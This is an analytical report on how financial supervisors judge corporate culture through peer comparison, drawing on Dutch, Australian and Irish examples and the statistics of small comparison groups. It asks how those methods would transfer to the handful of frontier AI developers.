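# Comparing safety culture across frontier AI developers when there are only a handful

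## What peer comparison does for a supervisor of culture

Culture supervision is a public authority's continuing assessment of how people in a firm behave, make decisions and speak up, with the power to demand changes. Bank supervisors added it to their older work of checking capital, loans and accounts after the 2008 financial crisis. Because there is no direct measure of culture, they judge one bank's habits partly by what they have seen at other banks.

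Some people propose supervising frontier AI developers much as governments supervise banks. These developers train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. A bank supervisor may have a hundred banks to compare, but fewer than a dozen companies develop frontier AI, and only three do on a strict count. How much of the bank supervisor's method would still work with so few companies depends on what the supervisor uses comparison for.

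### The Dutch programme

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, built the programme that supervisors elsewhere later studied. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a 2015 handbook for foreign colleagues, dates its start to 2010. *Moving from reflex to reflection* (DNB, 2023) dates it to 2011, possibly because the first review across several firms took place that year. DNB had concluded from the crisis that banks' governance structures were mostly adequate on paper but that their boards' behaviour was not. It hired specialists in behaviour and met scepticism from the industry and its own staff, some of whom thought this was work for consultants and far removed from facts and figures.

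DNB's examiners first observe how a board makes decisions, how its members lead and how they communicate. They then look for the explanation in group dynamics (who gets heard, who defers to whom) and in mindset, the beliefs that board members no longer notice they hold. By 2015 they had done 52 assessments according to the handbook's text, or 54 according to its table, which lists 20 banks, 17 insurers, 11 pension funds and 6 trust offices. More than half of the boards had serious problems with their culture. In a number of cases, the assessments led to board members losing their jobs.

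The central bank DNB declines to prescribe any one culture in its public description of the work, *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture*, because institutions differ. That is sensible, but an examiner who calls a board too deferential still needs something to measure the deference against. DNB's examiners ask whether the board's habits serve the firm's own objectives or create undue risk, and they also compare the firm's behaviour with that of similar firms.

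### One firm, or one question

Supervisors usually examine a single firm because something worries them. DNB's triggers include concerns from routine supervision and poor financial results. Examiners read minutes, interview people at several levels and may sit in on a board meeting, and the firm receives a confidential report. This method produces detailed findings, but they are hard to compare across firms. If one team visits a bank this spring and another team visits a second bank two years later with different questions, the differences between their reports could reflect the banks, the teams or the dates.

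In a horizontal review, also called a thematic review, the supervisor examines one topic at several firms at the same time, using the same method. DNB began in 2011 with a review of how financial firms take decisions. By 2013 it had also reviewed the effectiveness of boards and, more broadly, behaviour and culture. In 2014 it joined with the Dutch markets regulator to review firms' capacity for change. It looked at how several banks and insurers were handling large internal changes, and published the obstacles that kept recurring. Two more reviews followed in 2015, on risk culture and on root cause analysis.

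The choice of firms matters as much as the method. DNB based its 2023 account of Dutch and other euro-area banks on examinations of 19 of them, and a specific concern had prompted most of the examinations. Its finding that employees at about half of those banks saw little good example set at the top therefore can't be read as a rate for the sector.

In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, many current and former supervisors explain what they get from comparison. The statements used here come from the draft issued for comment, which was followed by the "Supervisors on Supervision" Final Report (2026) on 13 April of that year. The publisher has an interest in the subject. In a comment letter to US regulators, Starling (2021) described itself as a start-up that analyses banks' internal data to improve the management of risks, particularly those that stem from culture. It sells tools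 that measure culture, and a benchmark of culture across banks is the sort of thing they would produce. The supervisors describe what works in their experience and give no figures on how many banks changed course after hearing how they compared. The heading over these passages is also conditional, referring to the value that reliable peer reviews of culture would have "were we able to conduct" them.

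One contributor, Bryan Stirewalt, formerly chief executive of the Dubai Financial Services Authority, told Starling Insights that a supervisor should first review one piece of culture across the whole industry, such as whether staff keep to the bank's loan policy, and only then follow up at individual banks. Another contributor, whom the Starling Insights chapter does not name, values the announcement of a review as much as the review itself. When firms hear that the regulator is coming to look at a topic, they tidy up their practices in case they are in the sample. The announcement has this effect only if there are enough firms to sample from.

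### Four uses of comparison

David Bailey, who co-chairs the Supervisory Cooperation Group of the Basel Committee, the international body that sets standards for banks, told Starling Insights that a serious framework for culture would need three elements. The supervisor needs tools to assess the tone that leaders set, including how they weigh risk management against commercial aims. It also needs tools to assess how far that tone spreads, for instance by checking whether middle managers describe the same priorities as executives. Finally, it needs some way to compare a firm's culture with that of its peer group of similar firms.

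A supervisor that can look at only one firm can at least collect the evidence for the first two elements. Interpreting that evidence is harder, because executives and middle managers in any large company describe priorities somewhat differently, and someone has to decide how much difference is too much. The other two elements involve peer comparison even when nobody has asked for it.

**Peer comparison helps supervisors calibrate a judgment that has no natural unit.** Bailey contrasted culture with liquidity, a bank's ability to meet its payments. For liquidity, supervisors have an international standard, a list of data to collect and an agreed way of analysing the data, both for one bank and across banks. For culture they have very little of this. There is no rule for how often a chief risk officer should object in board meetings over a year. But if the risk officers at eleven banks object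 regularly and the one at the twelfth never does, the supervisor has reason to ask the twelfth bank why. Bailey called an outlier, a firm whose result is far enough from its peer group's to need explaining, an important supervisory signal. An outlier may not indicate a problem, since the twelfth bank may settle its arguments before the board meets.

Peer comparison works only if the firms are similar enough for a difference between them to be informative. Sharon Donnery, a member of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board, told Starling Insights that the ECB uses benchmarking a great deal because it directly supervises more than 100 significant banks. It sorts them by business model, from global banks to local retail lenders, and also considers size and complexity. Each division makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer banks in each group. With more than 100 banks, the ECB can divide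 them several times and still have enough in each group to compare.

Having many firms to compare does not solve every calibration problem. *Not Only a Corporate Matter* (Winokur, 2026), an article on the Starling study, quotes Starling's founder, Stephen Scott, as saying that when supervisors mean different things by "culture", examination teams look for different things and their findings become harder to compare across firms. If a supervisor assessed a hundred banks using a different definition for each, it would have no more basis for comparison than if it had assessed only one.

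Peer comparison can persuade a board that a finding is more than one examiner's opinion. Bill Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York from 2009 to 2018, told Starling Insights that when a bank thinks it is good at something, the regulator can answer that it is not, "because I've looked at how other banks do it." A bank can't check this itself because it can't see inside its rivals. (Starling has since appointed Dudley to its advisory board.) An unnamed contributor to the Starling Insights chapter describes a supervisor and a bank disagreeing about whether something looks right. Once the supervisor brings up the bank's peers, the dispute is no longer a matter of taste. Another unnamed contributor finds it powerful to tell a board that its firm is a "negative outlier" on some dimension, because directors know that their chief executive controls much of what they hear.

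Some evidence suggests that banks need the correction. DNB judged that roughly half of its 19 banks had an optimistic view of their own risk culture, and found less critical dialogue at those banks than at the rest. Sarah Dahlgren, former head of supervision at the New York Fed, recalled for Starling Insights that American banks were curious to try Dutch-style culture reviews partly because they believed their cultures were good and expected the reviews to confirm it. Policymakers in Washington would not agree to pilot the reviews, so the New York Fed turned to conferences, speeches and academic work instead.

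Supervisors of culture rely heavily on persuasion because the legal alternatives are weak. Stirewalt considers culture nearly impossible to enforce in the traditional way. A contributor to the Starling Insights chapter cites an Australian law, in force since 2001, under which prosecutors can establish a company's fault by proving that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. By 2025 no prosecutor had used it. So much of what makes a firm act on a supervisor's finding is the comparison itself, and that depends on the firm accepting the comparators as its peers. A bank that hears it is behind nineteen similar lenders can't easily argue that it is a special case, but a firm with only two rivals, both organised differently, can.

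**A supervisor can tell a firm how it compares without naming the others.** Stirewalt described telling a bank that it is number six on a list of 30, without telling it who the others are. The bank learns that it has a manageable distance to go, and it has a reason to move up. He hoped this would lead to a race to the top. He would also have supervisors reward a bank whose culture they trust, with an inspection every two years instead of every year or more leeway on acquisitions. Bailey's version is less like a ranking. He would tell a firm that it is in the middle of the pack on one thing, ahead on another and behind on a third, but he ruled out comparing it with "Bank B".

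DNB made every example in its handbook anonymous because firms would not trust a supervisor that passed on what it had learned about them, and it regretted that it could therefore offer no detailed case studies. It can still publish a good deal in the form of "at half of the banks" or "at one bank". Identifiability, the ease with which a reader can work out which bank is meant, stays low because there are many banks, and the wording itself gives the firm no protection.

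**Checking the supervisor's own leniency.** A team that supervises one bank for years comes to know it well and may also come to share its view of what is normal. This is a form of capture, in which a supervisor drifts towards the interests or outlook of the firms it oversees. Donnery said that the ECB has a second line of defence, a unit that reviews and compares its supervisors' decisions, so the benchmarking covers the authority as well as the banks. If one team keeps accepting explanations that other teams would reject, the comparison should show it.

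Her stated aim was consistency, but an authority can be consistently too lenient. In a speech that Winokur quotes, former Federal Reserve chair Janet Yellen said the US Federal Reserve's own review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that the burden of proof for escalating a concern had become too high and that examiners were reluctant to act against fast-growing banks. If every team has become more lenient in the same way, comparing the teams won't reveal it. Donnery said the ECB also compares its practice with that of supervisors abroad. That is a better check on a shared drift, but it requires other authorities that do the same job.

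### Peers and fixed standards

Bailey described good supervision as including both judging whether a firm meets requirements and benchmarking it against peers. The first uses a fixed standard, a stated level of practice that a firm meets or fails whatever other firms do. The two tasks can lead to opposite judgments of the same firm. If five firms answer 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 percent of their employees' safety warnings within a month, the firm at 50 percent ranks first among its peers but would fail a standard that required a higher percentage.

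- Judged against its peers, the firm at 50 percent is the best of the five.
- Judged against a fixed standard of 95 percent, all five fail.

Something like this has probably happened. If more than half of the boards that DNB had assessed by 2015 had serious cultural problems, then so did the board in the middle, and a supervisor who told its members that they were in the middle of the group would have reassured them about a serious problem. (DNB chose firms by risk, so the middle of this group was likely worse than the middle of the industry.) Stirewalt quoted Chuck Prince, the former head of Citigroup, on having to get up and dance for as long as the music is playing, and concluded that bad culture becomes a risk to the whole system once it is the industry's accepted norm. Similarly, bankers at different firms colluded to rig benchmark interest rates, and a bank whose traders joined in would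 not have stood out from the others that took part.

Comparison may even make this worse. A contributor to the Starling Insights chapter describes Britain's Financial Services Culture Board, an industry body, as using peer comparisons to establish cultural norms. This is useful when the peers' cultures are good, but when they are poor, the pressure to conform pulls the better firms down towards the rest.

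Fixed standards would let a supervisor assess a single firm without any peers, but they are hard to write. Bailey pointed out that even the "three lines of defence", a common scheme for dividing the control of risk between business units, risk managers and auditors, is not universally agreed, and culture is harder still. Standards that everyone can accept tend to cover things a firm can document, such as whether it has a channel for whistleblowers, while an examiner of culture wants to know whether anyone dares to use it. Bailey also conceded that peer comparison has a similar problem, since the supervisor must judge what counts as good practice before it can say who is ahead. Supervisors of culture seem to need both fixed standards and peer comparison, and to have used a large peer group to make up for standards they have not managed to write.

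### How many frontier AI developers there are

As of December 2026, a narrow count of frontier AI developers includes only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies with the strongest publicly available models. All three are American, although Google runs much of its AI research from London.

A wider definition includes companies whose best models are some months behind. It adds Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI in China, for a total of nine. An even looser definition would add Mistral, in France, and perhaps a few others. The exact number is a matter of judgment and changes as companies catch up or fall behind, but no reasonable definition gives anything close to 30.

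The four Chinese companies have their headquarters outside US and European jurisdiction. An American or European authority might set conditions on what they sell in its market, but it could hardly expect to interview their staff in Beijing or Hangzhou or observe their boards, and culture supervision consists largely of such interviews and observation. The other five of the nine companies are not much alike. AI is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google, Meta and SpaceX each develop AI inside a much larger company with other businesses. If a supervisor sorted the five by business model, as the ECB sorts its banks, it would have one group of two and one of three.

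With so few developers, each of the four uses of comparison is in doubt, for different reasons. Regulators in banking, auditing, water supply and nuclear power have already worked with small or shrinking groups, and their experience bears on three questions. The first is what a supervisor can infer. If one developer of three differs from the other two, it may be an outlier, or all three may simply have different cultures, and statistics are little help in telling which when the group is so small. The second is who can be identified. Telling one of two firms that it ranked second also reveals who ranked first, both to that firm and to anyone else who sees the result, whereas a firm ranked sixth of 30 would not learn who ranked fifth. The third is what gives the supervisor leverage over a firm that can dismiss its few rivals as too different to compare.

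## Australia's staff survey of 61 financial institutions

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises Australia's banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) funds. In 2021 and 2022 it surveyed staff at 61 of these institutions about risk culture. The survey produced percentages, whereas DNB's examiners produce descriptions from watching boards and interviewing people. The percentages make it possible to calculate how much a comparison loses as the number of firms falls. The 61 institutions included a group of 18 banks, only five of which were large.

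### How the survey worked

APRA's work on culture goes back to its 2018 inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had mismanaged risks outside its lending and trading. Other institutions then assessed their own risk governance, but self-assessments are hard to compare because each firm applies its own standard. In the survey, APRA asked the same questions of all employees at every firm, from executives to people who manage nobody.

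According to APRA's *Transforming risk culture*, the questionnaire had about 40 questions, each on one of ten dimensions of risk culture. Some dimensions concern behaviour, such as whether people pass bad news upwards and challenge decisions, and others concern formal arrangements, such as controls and the division of responsibilities. On incentives, APRA's *Risk culture 10 dimensions* describes a firm that rewards good risk behaviour and imposes proportionate consequences for poor behaviour. A firm's score on a dimension was the percentage of "agree" or "strongly agree" answers. APRA discarded replies from people who failed an extra question that checked whether they were reading.

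APRA tried the survey on ten general insurers in March and April 2021. It invited about 11,600 employees, and on average 62 percent of a firm's staff replied. A fifth of respondents failed the attention check, noticeably more than when APRA had surveyed firms one at a time. When APRA sorted the scores into quartiles, two insurers were mostly in the top quartile and four others had most of the bottom-quartile scores. Quartiles only compare insurers with each other, so some will rank at the top and some at the bottom however good or bad the whole group is. APRA warned the leading insurers that they had room to improve on all ten dimensions.

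APRA surveyed the banks between October and December 2021. *No room for complacency on bank risk culture* reports on 18 of them: the five largest, which APRA calls the majors, and 13 others, a mix of regional banks, foreign banks' Australian operations, and customer-owned mutual banks, credit unions and building societies. APRA sent about 165,500 invitations. The response rate was 42 percent at the majors and 59 percent at the others, and only 6 to 7 percent of respondents failed the attention check. That implies somewhere between 65,000 and 91,000 usable replies.

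Another 33 insurers and superannuation funds brought the total to 61. In a November 2022 speech, APRA (2022) said that more than 230,000 employees had been invited and that it had met with every institution to discuss its results. It knew of only a few other supervisors that collect such data directly.

### What the banks' staff reported

Across the 18 banks, the gap between the highest and lowest levels of agreement was 22 to 28 percentage points on each of four questions about whether risk management was effective and properly resourced. On average, a third of respondents did not agree that they had the budget, systems and skills to improve risk management.

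APRA found an even wider gap among executives. Their agreement that people across the organisation understood their roles under the three lines of defence varied by 42 points from bank to bank. The gap was 24 points when they were asked whether individuals in their own business were clear about their responsibilities for risk. Part of the 42-point gap may come from the small size of some executive teams. If a small mutual bank has ten executives, one changed answer moves its score by ten points.

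Non-response is a problem for the whole survey. More than half of the majors' employees did not reply, and they may have had different views from those who did. If the most enthusiastic staff answered at one bank and the most aggrieved at another, the banks' scores would differ even if their cultures were the same.

There is some evidence that the survey results reflected real strengths and weaknesses. For most of the banks, APRA saw a clear correlation between the results and its own experience of supervising them. Where a bank's employees were less positive about a particular dimension or business unit, APRA's supervisors had often already identified a weakness there. However, APRA does not report how often the two agreed, and the people judging the match had presumably seen both sets of findings. The match was also between weaker and stronger areas within each bank, so it supports using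 the survey to find a bank's weak areas more than using it to rank banks.

APRA stressed that the results reflect employees' responses, not its own assessment of any bank's risk culture, and that neither a bank nor APRA could determine that culture from the survey alone. Supervisors were to read the scores alongside breach reports, progress on earlier promises and their own meetings with the bank.

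### The second round

When APRA published the bank results, it saw value in repeating the survey periodically but had not decided when. Guerdon Associates, in *APRA – Bank Risk Culture survey implications* (2022), regretted that APRA had not compared the results with its 2018 work on culture and governance, so readers could not tell whether the banks had improved.

APRA has since repeated the full survey for insurers. APRA's *Interim Policy and Supervision Priorities update* (2024) announced the new round in January 2024 and said APRA would write to the insurers it wanted to take part. APRA's *Corporate Plan 2024-25* (2024) listed a comprehensive survey of insurers in the first two of its supervisory tiers. In October 2025, APRA board member Smith (2025) said in *From risk to resilience* that the latest survey had found problems among claims and technology staff that needed urgent attention.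 Insurance Business' *APRA details insurance sector resilience and regulatory priorities* reports that progress varied between insurers and that APRA gave them feedback.

For the banks, APRA planned a lighter "pulse survey", in which selected banks would add a few of APRA's questions to their own staff surveys and pass on the findings. It was scheduled to run until early 2025. This approach is cheaper and spares staff a second questionnaire, but it makes banks harder to compare, because each bank asks at a different time and alongside different questions, and employees may answer their employer less frankly than they would answer a regulator. APRA's *Corporate Plan 2025-26* (2025) lists no further risk culture survey among its priorities for any industry, so the full survey of late 2021 appears to be the only one the banks have had.

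### Sixty-one firms, eighteen or five

The 61 institutions include pension funds and banks, whose staff do different work under different rules, so a difference between their scores is hard to interpret. The 18 banks are more alike, but APRA found that their results also varied by type. Staff at the major and foreign banks agreed with the survey's statements at similar rates, while staff at the regional and customer-owned banks agreed less. APRA thought this probably reflected how complex the businesses were and how mature their risk management was. A major bank therefore has only four peers to compare itself with, even though the survey reached more than 230,000 people.

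A supervisor might use a common rule of thumb and call a firm an outlier if its score is more than two standard deviations from the group's average. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores are typically scattered around their average.) If four of five banks score 70 percent and the fifth scores 20, the average is 60 and the fifth bank is 40 points below it. But the fifth bank's own score raises the standard deviation to 22.4 points, so the bank is only 1.8 standard deviations from the average and the rule doesn't flag it. The distance would still be 1.8 standard deviations if the fifth bank had scored 60 or zero.

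The same thing happens in any group of *n* firms. If all but one have the same score and the other differs from them by *d*, that firm is *d*(*n*−1)/*n* from the average, and the sample standard deviation is *d*/√*n*. The firm is therefore (*n*−1)/√*n* standard deviations from the average, which is the furthest any firm can be. This limit is 7.7 standard deviations for 61 firms, 4.0 for 18 and 1.8 for five. A two-deviation rule can therefore never flag any of five firms. It needs at least six, and with six it works only if the other five have nearly identical scores. These limits apply however the firms' scores are distributed.

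A better method leaves the suspect firm out and compares it with the average and standard deviation of the others. The supervisor can then calculate a 95 percent prediction interval, the range in which one more firm of the same kind would fall 95 percent of the time. The interval extends *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*m*) on either side of the others' average, where *m* is the number of other firms and *s* is their standard deviation. The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t distribution with *m*−1 degrees of freedom. It is larger when there are fewer firms, because normal variation is harder to estimate from a small group, and rises from 2.0 with 60 other firms to 3.2 with four.

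The table gives both measures and the chance that a particular firm comes last by luck. It also includes rows for nine and three firms, the numbers of frontier AI developers by the looser and the stricter count.

| Firms in the group | Furthest any firm can be from the group average (standard deviations) | Distance from the other firms' average that puts a firm outside the 95% interval (standard deviations) | Chance that a given firm ranks last by luck |
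|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 1.6% |
| 18 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 5.6% |
| 9 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 11% |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 15.6 | 33% |

The supervisor loses little ability to detect outliers when the number of firms falls from 61 to 18, but loses a lot when it falls from 18 to five. With three firms, the method is practically useless because a firm would have to be 15.6 standard deviations from its two rivals to stand out, and hardly any firm ever will be. With two firms, the method can't be used at all because a standard deviation can't be calculated from the one remaining firm.

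The interval assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, that the firms are independent draws from one population, and that the supervisor chooses which firm to test before seeing the scores. These assumptions hold only partly in practice. Banks are not independent, because they hire from one another and use the same consultants. A supervisor also normally looks at every firm and worries about the worst, which produces false alarms. If each sound firm has a 5 percent chance of being flagged, the supervisor should expect about three false alarms among 61 sound firms, about one among 18, and one in every four surveys of five firms. To keep the chance of any false alarm among five firms to 5 percent, the supervisor would have to raise the threshold from 3.6 standard deviations to about 6.5.

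The last column gives each firm's chance of coming last if there are no real differences between the firms, which is 1/*n*. Coming last of 61 is therefore stronger evidence of a real weakness than coming last of five, which may be due to chance. The problem gets worse when banks are compared on ten dimensions. Each of five equally good banks would, on average, come last on two of the ten, and a supervisor could truthfully tell all five that they trail their peers on something.

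APRA's published gaps give a rough idea of what this means in percentage points. If scores are normally distributed, the highest and lowest of 18 are on average about 3.6 standard deviations apart, so gaps of 22 to 28 points suggest a standard deviation of six to eight points. Assuming a standard deviation of seven, one of the 18 banks would have to be about 15 points from the average of the rest to fall outside the interval. With only the five majors, a bank would have to be about 25 points from the average of the other four, which is about the gap between the highest and lowest of all 18 banks on those questions. The majors are probably more alike than the 18 are, which would lower the 25-point figure, but four banks are too few to estimate by how much.

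Small groups also look more uniform than they are. Five banks drawn at random from the same population would show a gap of only 14 to 18 points between the best and worst scores, just because fewer banks means fewer chances of an extreme score. A supervisor who saw the smaller gap might wrongly conclude that the large banks had become more alike.

Having few firms raises the threshold mostly because the supervisor doesn't know how much variation is normal. It may be able to lower the threshold by estimating normal variation from other data. If APRA assumed that the majors vary as much as all 18 banks do, and treated the banks' seven-point standard deviation as known, the threshold for one major against the other four would fall from 3.6 standard deviations to 2.2, or about 15 points. With only three firms, it would be 2.4 standard deviations. But the firm being judged could dispute the assumption.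 For AI developers, the figure for normal variation would have to come from another kind of company, perhaps banks or large software firms, and a developer could reasonably question whether those are comparable.

A supervisor doesn't have to meet a statistical threshold before asking a question. If one bank of five scores ten points below the others, asking it why takes little effort, and the answer may be useful. But the supervisor can't treat the gap as proof, and a firm that doesn't want to change will probably notice this.

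### More replies, the same number of banks

APRA had plenty of data about each bank, including the majors. If 1,000 randomly chosen employees reply and 70 percent of them agree with a statement, the figure for the whole staff is probably within 2.8 points of that. With 10,000 replies, the margin shrinks to 0.9 points. But a more exact score for one bank doesn't show how much sound banks normally differ from one another, and uncertainty about that pushed the threshold up.

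We can put numbers on this by using the same seven points for the real variation between banks and adding the sampling error. With five banks and 1,000 replies from each, one bank must be 25.4 points from the average of the others to fall outside the interval. Collecting 10,000 replies from each bank lowers that to 25.0 points, so ten times as many replies gain the supervisor less than half a point. Adding a sixth bank, with only 1,000 replies from each, lowers the threshold to 21.7 points. Losing one of the five raises it to 35.5. (The regulator of the English and Welsh water companies puts a money value on losing a comparator.)

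More replies do help when the question is about one bank, because they let the supervisor break the results down by smaller units without too much noise and see changes from year to year more easily. So a supervisor of very few firms with very many employees has good reason to compare units within each firm and track each firm over time.

### Comparing a firm with itself

APRA compared each business area with the rest of its own firm and with the same area at other firms. In the pilot, underwriters and customer service staff were among the most negative. At the banks, technology staff were the least sure who was responsible for what. In the second insurance survey, technology and claims staff were among those who gave less favourable answers.

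In the first kind of comparison, all the units have the same chief executive, pay policy and bad press, so none of these can explain why one unit scores below another. The supervisor also learns where to look next. But the comparison can't show whether the difference is unusual. A supervisor that had surveyed only one bank would have seen unhappy technologists and looked for a fault in that bank's technology department. APRA surveyed 18, so it could see that the pattern was common among technologists. The technologists may still have a problem, but one bank's management is a less likely cause.

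A firm-wide problem is even harder to detect by comparing units. If every unit in a bank is equally reluctant to challenge the chief executive, no unit stands out and the comparison looks reassuring.

Comparing levels of seniority avoids some of this difficulty, because senior and junior staff are describing the same organisation. APRA found an eight-point gap between bank executives and staff with no management role on whether people feel safe to speak up, and the same gap on whether people admit their mistakes. Three-quarters of executives thought their bank had committed enough resources to improving risk management, while legal, risk and compliance staff were far less positive. A supervisor could find gaps like these at a single firm. They also provide a rough target, since a board would hardly want the gap to grow once it learned that executives see more safety than their staff do.

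Judging how large a gap is normal requires data from many organisations. APRA had such data when it described declining psychological safety at lower levels as a common pattern. Its interpretation of the results for legal, risk and compliance staff shows how easy it is to fit an explanation to the data when there is no benchmark. In the insurance pilot, these employees were among the most positive of any business area, and APRA thought this was likely because managing risk is their job. At the banks, they were less positive than executives, and APRA called that common too, explaining that these employees know best what needs improving. The findings are compatible, since the first compares risk staff with other departments on all ten dimensions and the second compares them with executives on three questions. Both explanations are plausible, but a supervisor with results from only one firm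 could have explained either finding or its opposite.

Repeated surveys allow a firm to be compared with its own past. The firm can't object that the comparison is with a different business model, at least if it hasn't reorganised between surveys, and having more replies makes smaller changes detectable. With 1,000 replies in each of two surveys, a change of about four points is more than sampling error would normally produce, and with 10,000 in each, the same is true of a change of 1.3 points.

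Sampling error is only part of the variation in a firm's score. A round of redundancies or a popular new chief executive can shift everyone's answers at once, so the supervisor needs several years of results to know how much the score normally varies. Years of results are scarce too, and comparing this year's score with four earlier ones involves the same threshold of 3.6 standard deviations as comparing one bank with four others. A firm's score probably varies less from year to year than scores vary between firms, so the standard deviation would be smaller and the test may detect smaller changes. But each year's score tends to resemble the last, so four years provide less information than four firms would. Quarterly surveys produce more scores, but these resemble one another even more than annual scores do.

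A firm's past scores also don't show why its score changed. If a bank's scores fall by six points in the year of a public scandal at a rival, its staff may simply have become more alert to problems. A supervisor who could see the same fall at 17 other banks would suspect this. Scores can even fall because a firm is improving, for example when better-trained employees notice faults they used to miss. They can also rise because managers have learned which answers the regulator likes. Comparing scores over time requires the questions to stay the same, and APRA was already revising its questions after the pilot.

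A regulator can still put heavy pressure on a firm by pointing to the firm's own history. In 2019 APRA made ANZ, one of the five largest banks, hold an extra A$500 million of capital because of weaknesses in how it managed operational risk. APRA added A$250 million in 2024 and raised the total to A$1 billion in 2025. According to FX News Group's *APRA accepts Court Enforceable Undertaking from ANZ*, APRA had long been concerned that the bank's risk culture was reactive, had repeatedly reviewed its efforts to fix the weaknesses, and found the weaknesses still present across the bank. APRA could have made that argument even if ANZ had been the only bank in Australia. But it needed the legal power to demand more capital and a clear enough idea of acceptable risk management to say that ANZ still fell short. Even with both, six years of pressure had not fixed the problem.

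## Ireland's review of five retail banks

In 2018 the Central Bank of Ireland reviewed the culture of the country's five main retail banks. It had no other main retail banks to compare them with, whereas APRA, the Australian regulator, could compare its five largest banks with 13 others. The Central Bank partly made up for this by working with DNB, the Dutch central bank, whose examiners had already assessed dozens of Dutch institutions. It also had to publish its findings without identifying any bank, although the public knew which five it had examined.

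The review followed a scandal over tracker mortgages, home loans whose interest rate stays a fixed margin above the European Central Bank's main rate. These loans became cheap when the ECB cut its rate after the financial crisis. Lenders denied them to customers who were entitled to them, or charged those customers the wrong rate, and some customers lost their homes. By February 2019, the Central Bank of Ireland had made lenders return €647 million to 39,800 customers, according to *Why culture matters* by Derville Rowland (2019), then the bank's director general for financial conduct. In October 2017, the finance minister had asked the Central Bank to report on the retail banks' culture, the risks it created and what could be done about them.

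The five banks were AIB, Bank of Ireland, Permanent TSB, Ulster Bank and KBC. Ulster Bank was the Irish subsidiary of a British banking group, and KBC was the Irish subsidiary of a Belgian one.

### How the reviewers worked

The Central Bank of Ireland's *Behaviour and Culture of the Irish Retail Banks* (2018) describes the review's method. The reviewers focused on each bank's executive committee, the senior executives who run the bank day to day on the board's behalf. They first spent about 1,400 hours over two months reading documents, including strategies, organisation charts, role descriptions and the banks' own staff surveys.

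The reviewers then picked about two recent decisions at each bank and traced how the bank had reached them. Each decision had to affect several parts of the bank and involve a conflict between customers' interests and profit. The reviewers wanted real examples of how the executives behaved, because these are harder to make look good than interview answers. They didn't judge whether the decisions were right.

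About 100 people at each bank, mainly managers just below the executive committee, completed the same survey about how the executives led and worked together. About 15 people at each bank, most of them members of the executive committee, answered a longer set of open questions and then gave an interview of about 90 minutes. The reviewers also sat in on two executive meetings at each bank, for a total of more than 30 hours across the five banks.

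They sorted this material under DNB's usual headings and added parts of the Central Bank's model for assessing risks to consumers, such as whether staff speak up and what each bank rewards. The exercise took six months. The Central Bank called the result a snapshot of one layer of each bank, not a full assessment of its culture.

### What they found

All five banks had recently taken steps to give customers' interests more weight, but they still had much to do. Many of the problems came from habits formed in the financial crisis. Executives spent their time on urgent matters and had little left for planning. Some went back to giving orders when under pressure. Senior managers kept sending operational decisions up to the executive committee, whose members found it hard to delegate them, so the committee's agenda filled with decisions that others should have made.

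The reviewers also thought many of the banks were too optimistic. Executives measured their progress against the crisis, and reasoned that a bank that had survived it could surely change its culture. This is a weakness of comparing a firm with its own past, because almost anything looks like progress if the past was bad enough.

Each bank received its own confidential report. The Central Bank of Ireland required each one to submit an action plan for its particular problems and a separate plan for improving diversity among its senior staff. According to the Central Bank, the banks acknowledged the findings.

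Gráinne McEvoy, the Central Bank's director of consumer protection, reported in *Good Worth Working For* (2019) that only one bank had submitted a "truly considered, comprehensive plan". Some of the other plans named nobody responsible for carrying out the actions, and some showed little sign of board involvement. The banks were happy to set up sub-committees and appoint consumer advocates, but struggled to describe how behaviour should change.

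This is a poor result, given how much leverage the Central Bank had. It was investigating all five banks over tracker mortgages, and it had imposed its largest fine ever, on Permanent TSB, five days before McEvoy spoke. The minister had called in the chief executives to express his displeasure. Rowland had met every board to tell its members they were responsible for their bank's culture. With this much pressure on the banks, nobody can tell how much the quality of the review contributed to their acceptance of it. It does seem that a firm under pressure can agree with a finding and write a plan without thinking very hard about either.

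### What stood in for a large peer group

The reviewers relied on studying each bank in depth, using identical methods at all five, challenging one another's conclusions, and bringing in people who had seen many other institutions. A supervisor with a hundred banks needs these practices less.

The review involved roughly 280 hours of reading, 22 hours of interviews and six hours of observed meetings per bank. This is a good way to establish what happens inside one bank. If the survey shows that managers wait for permission, interviewees explain why, a traced decision shows managers doing it and the committee's agenda is full of small matters, then the bank has a problem with delegation, whatever happens at other banks. The traced decisions are the thinnest part of the evidence. If a committee neglects customers in half of its decisions, there is a one in four chance that two randomly chosen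 decisions will both look fine. The executives also knew they were being watched in meetings, and two meetings may not be enough for people to forget it.

An in-depth review of a few firms can't show what is normal, such as how much of its time a sound executive committee spends on emergencies.

Using identical methods helps more directly with comparison, as in any horizontal review. The Central Bank also required the managers to complete the survey, so it probably had less trouble with non-response than APRA did. But five results, even comparable ones, are too few for a statistical test to detect anything except an extreme outlier.

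The Irish reviewers faced a worse difficulty because the banks shared their main problems. The five had come through the same crash, in which the state put almost €67 billion into the country's banks, and they answered to the same supervisor. If the reviewers had only compared them with one another, a committee that spent most of its time on emergencies would have looked fairly ordinary. They could criticise it because they also asked whether the bank's habits served its customers. Irish banks have a legal duty to act in their customers' best interests, which is a fixed standard, though a vague one. Some bankers also made comparisons beyond the five banks. One told the reviewers that the bank still had some way to go compared with the best customer-centred companies in the world.

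Internal challenge guards against a different mistake, that of examiners seeing what they expect to see. At least two examiners attended every interview and meeting. The team included both supervisors and psychologists, and colleagues critically reviewed its interpretations. These checks should catch one person's odd reading of a meeting, but they are much less likely to catch an assumption that the whole team shares. In 2018 that assumption could easily have been that the banks' cultures were poor, since it would have been hard to conclude otherwise after the mortgage scandal and with a minister waiting for the report. The Central Bank doesn't report how often the examiners disagreed or how often a challenge changed a finding, so it is hard to know how rigorous the challenge was.

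The Dutch examiners' experience is the closest substitute for the missing peers. It is the only one of the four substitutes that adds firms to the comparison, while the others draw more information from the same five banks. Someone who has watched dozens of boards argue, or fail to argue, can judge what is unusual much better than someone who has watched five. Visiting examiners are also at less risk of capture, since they won't have to deal with the same banks next year.

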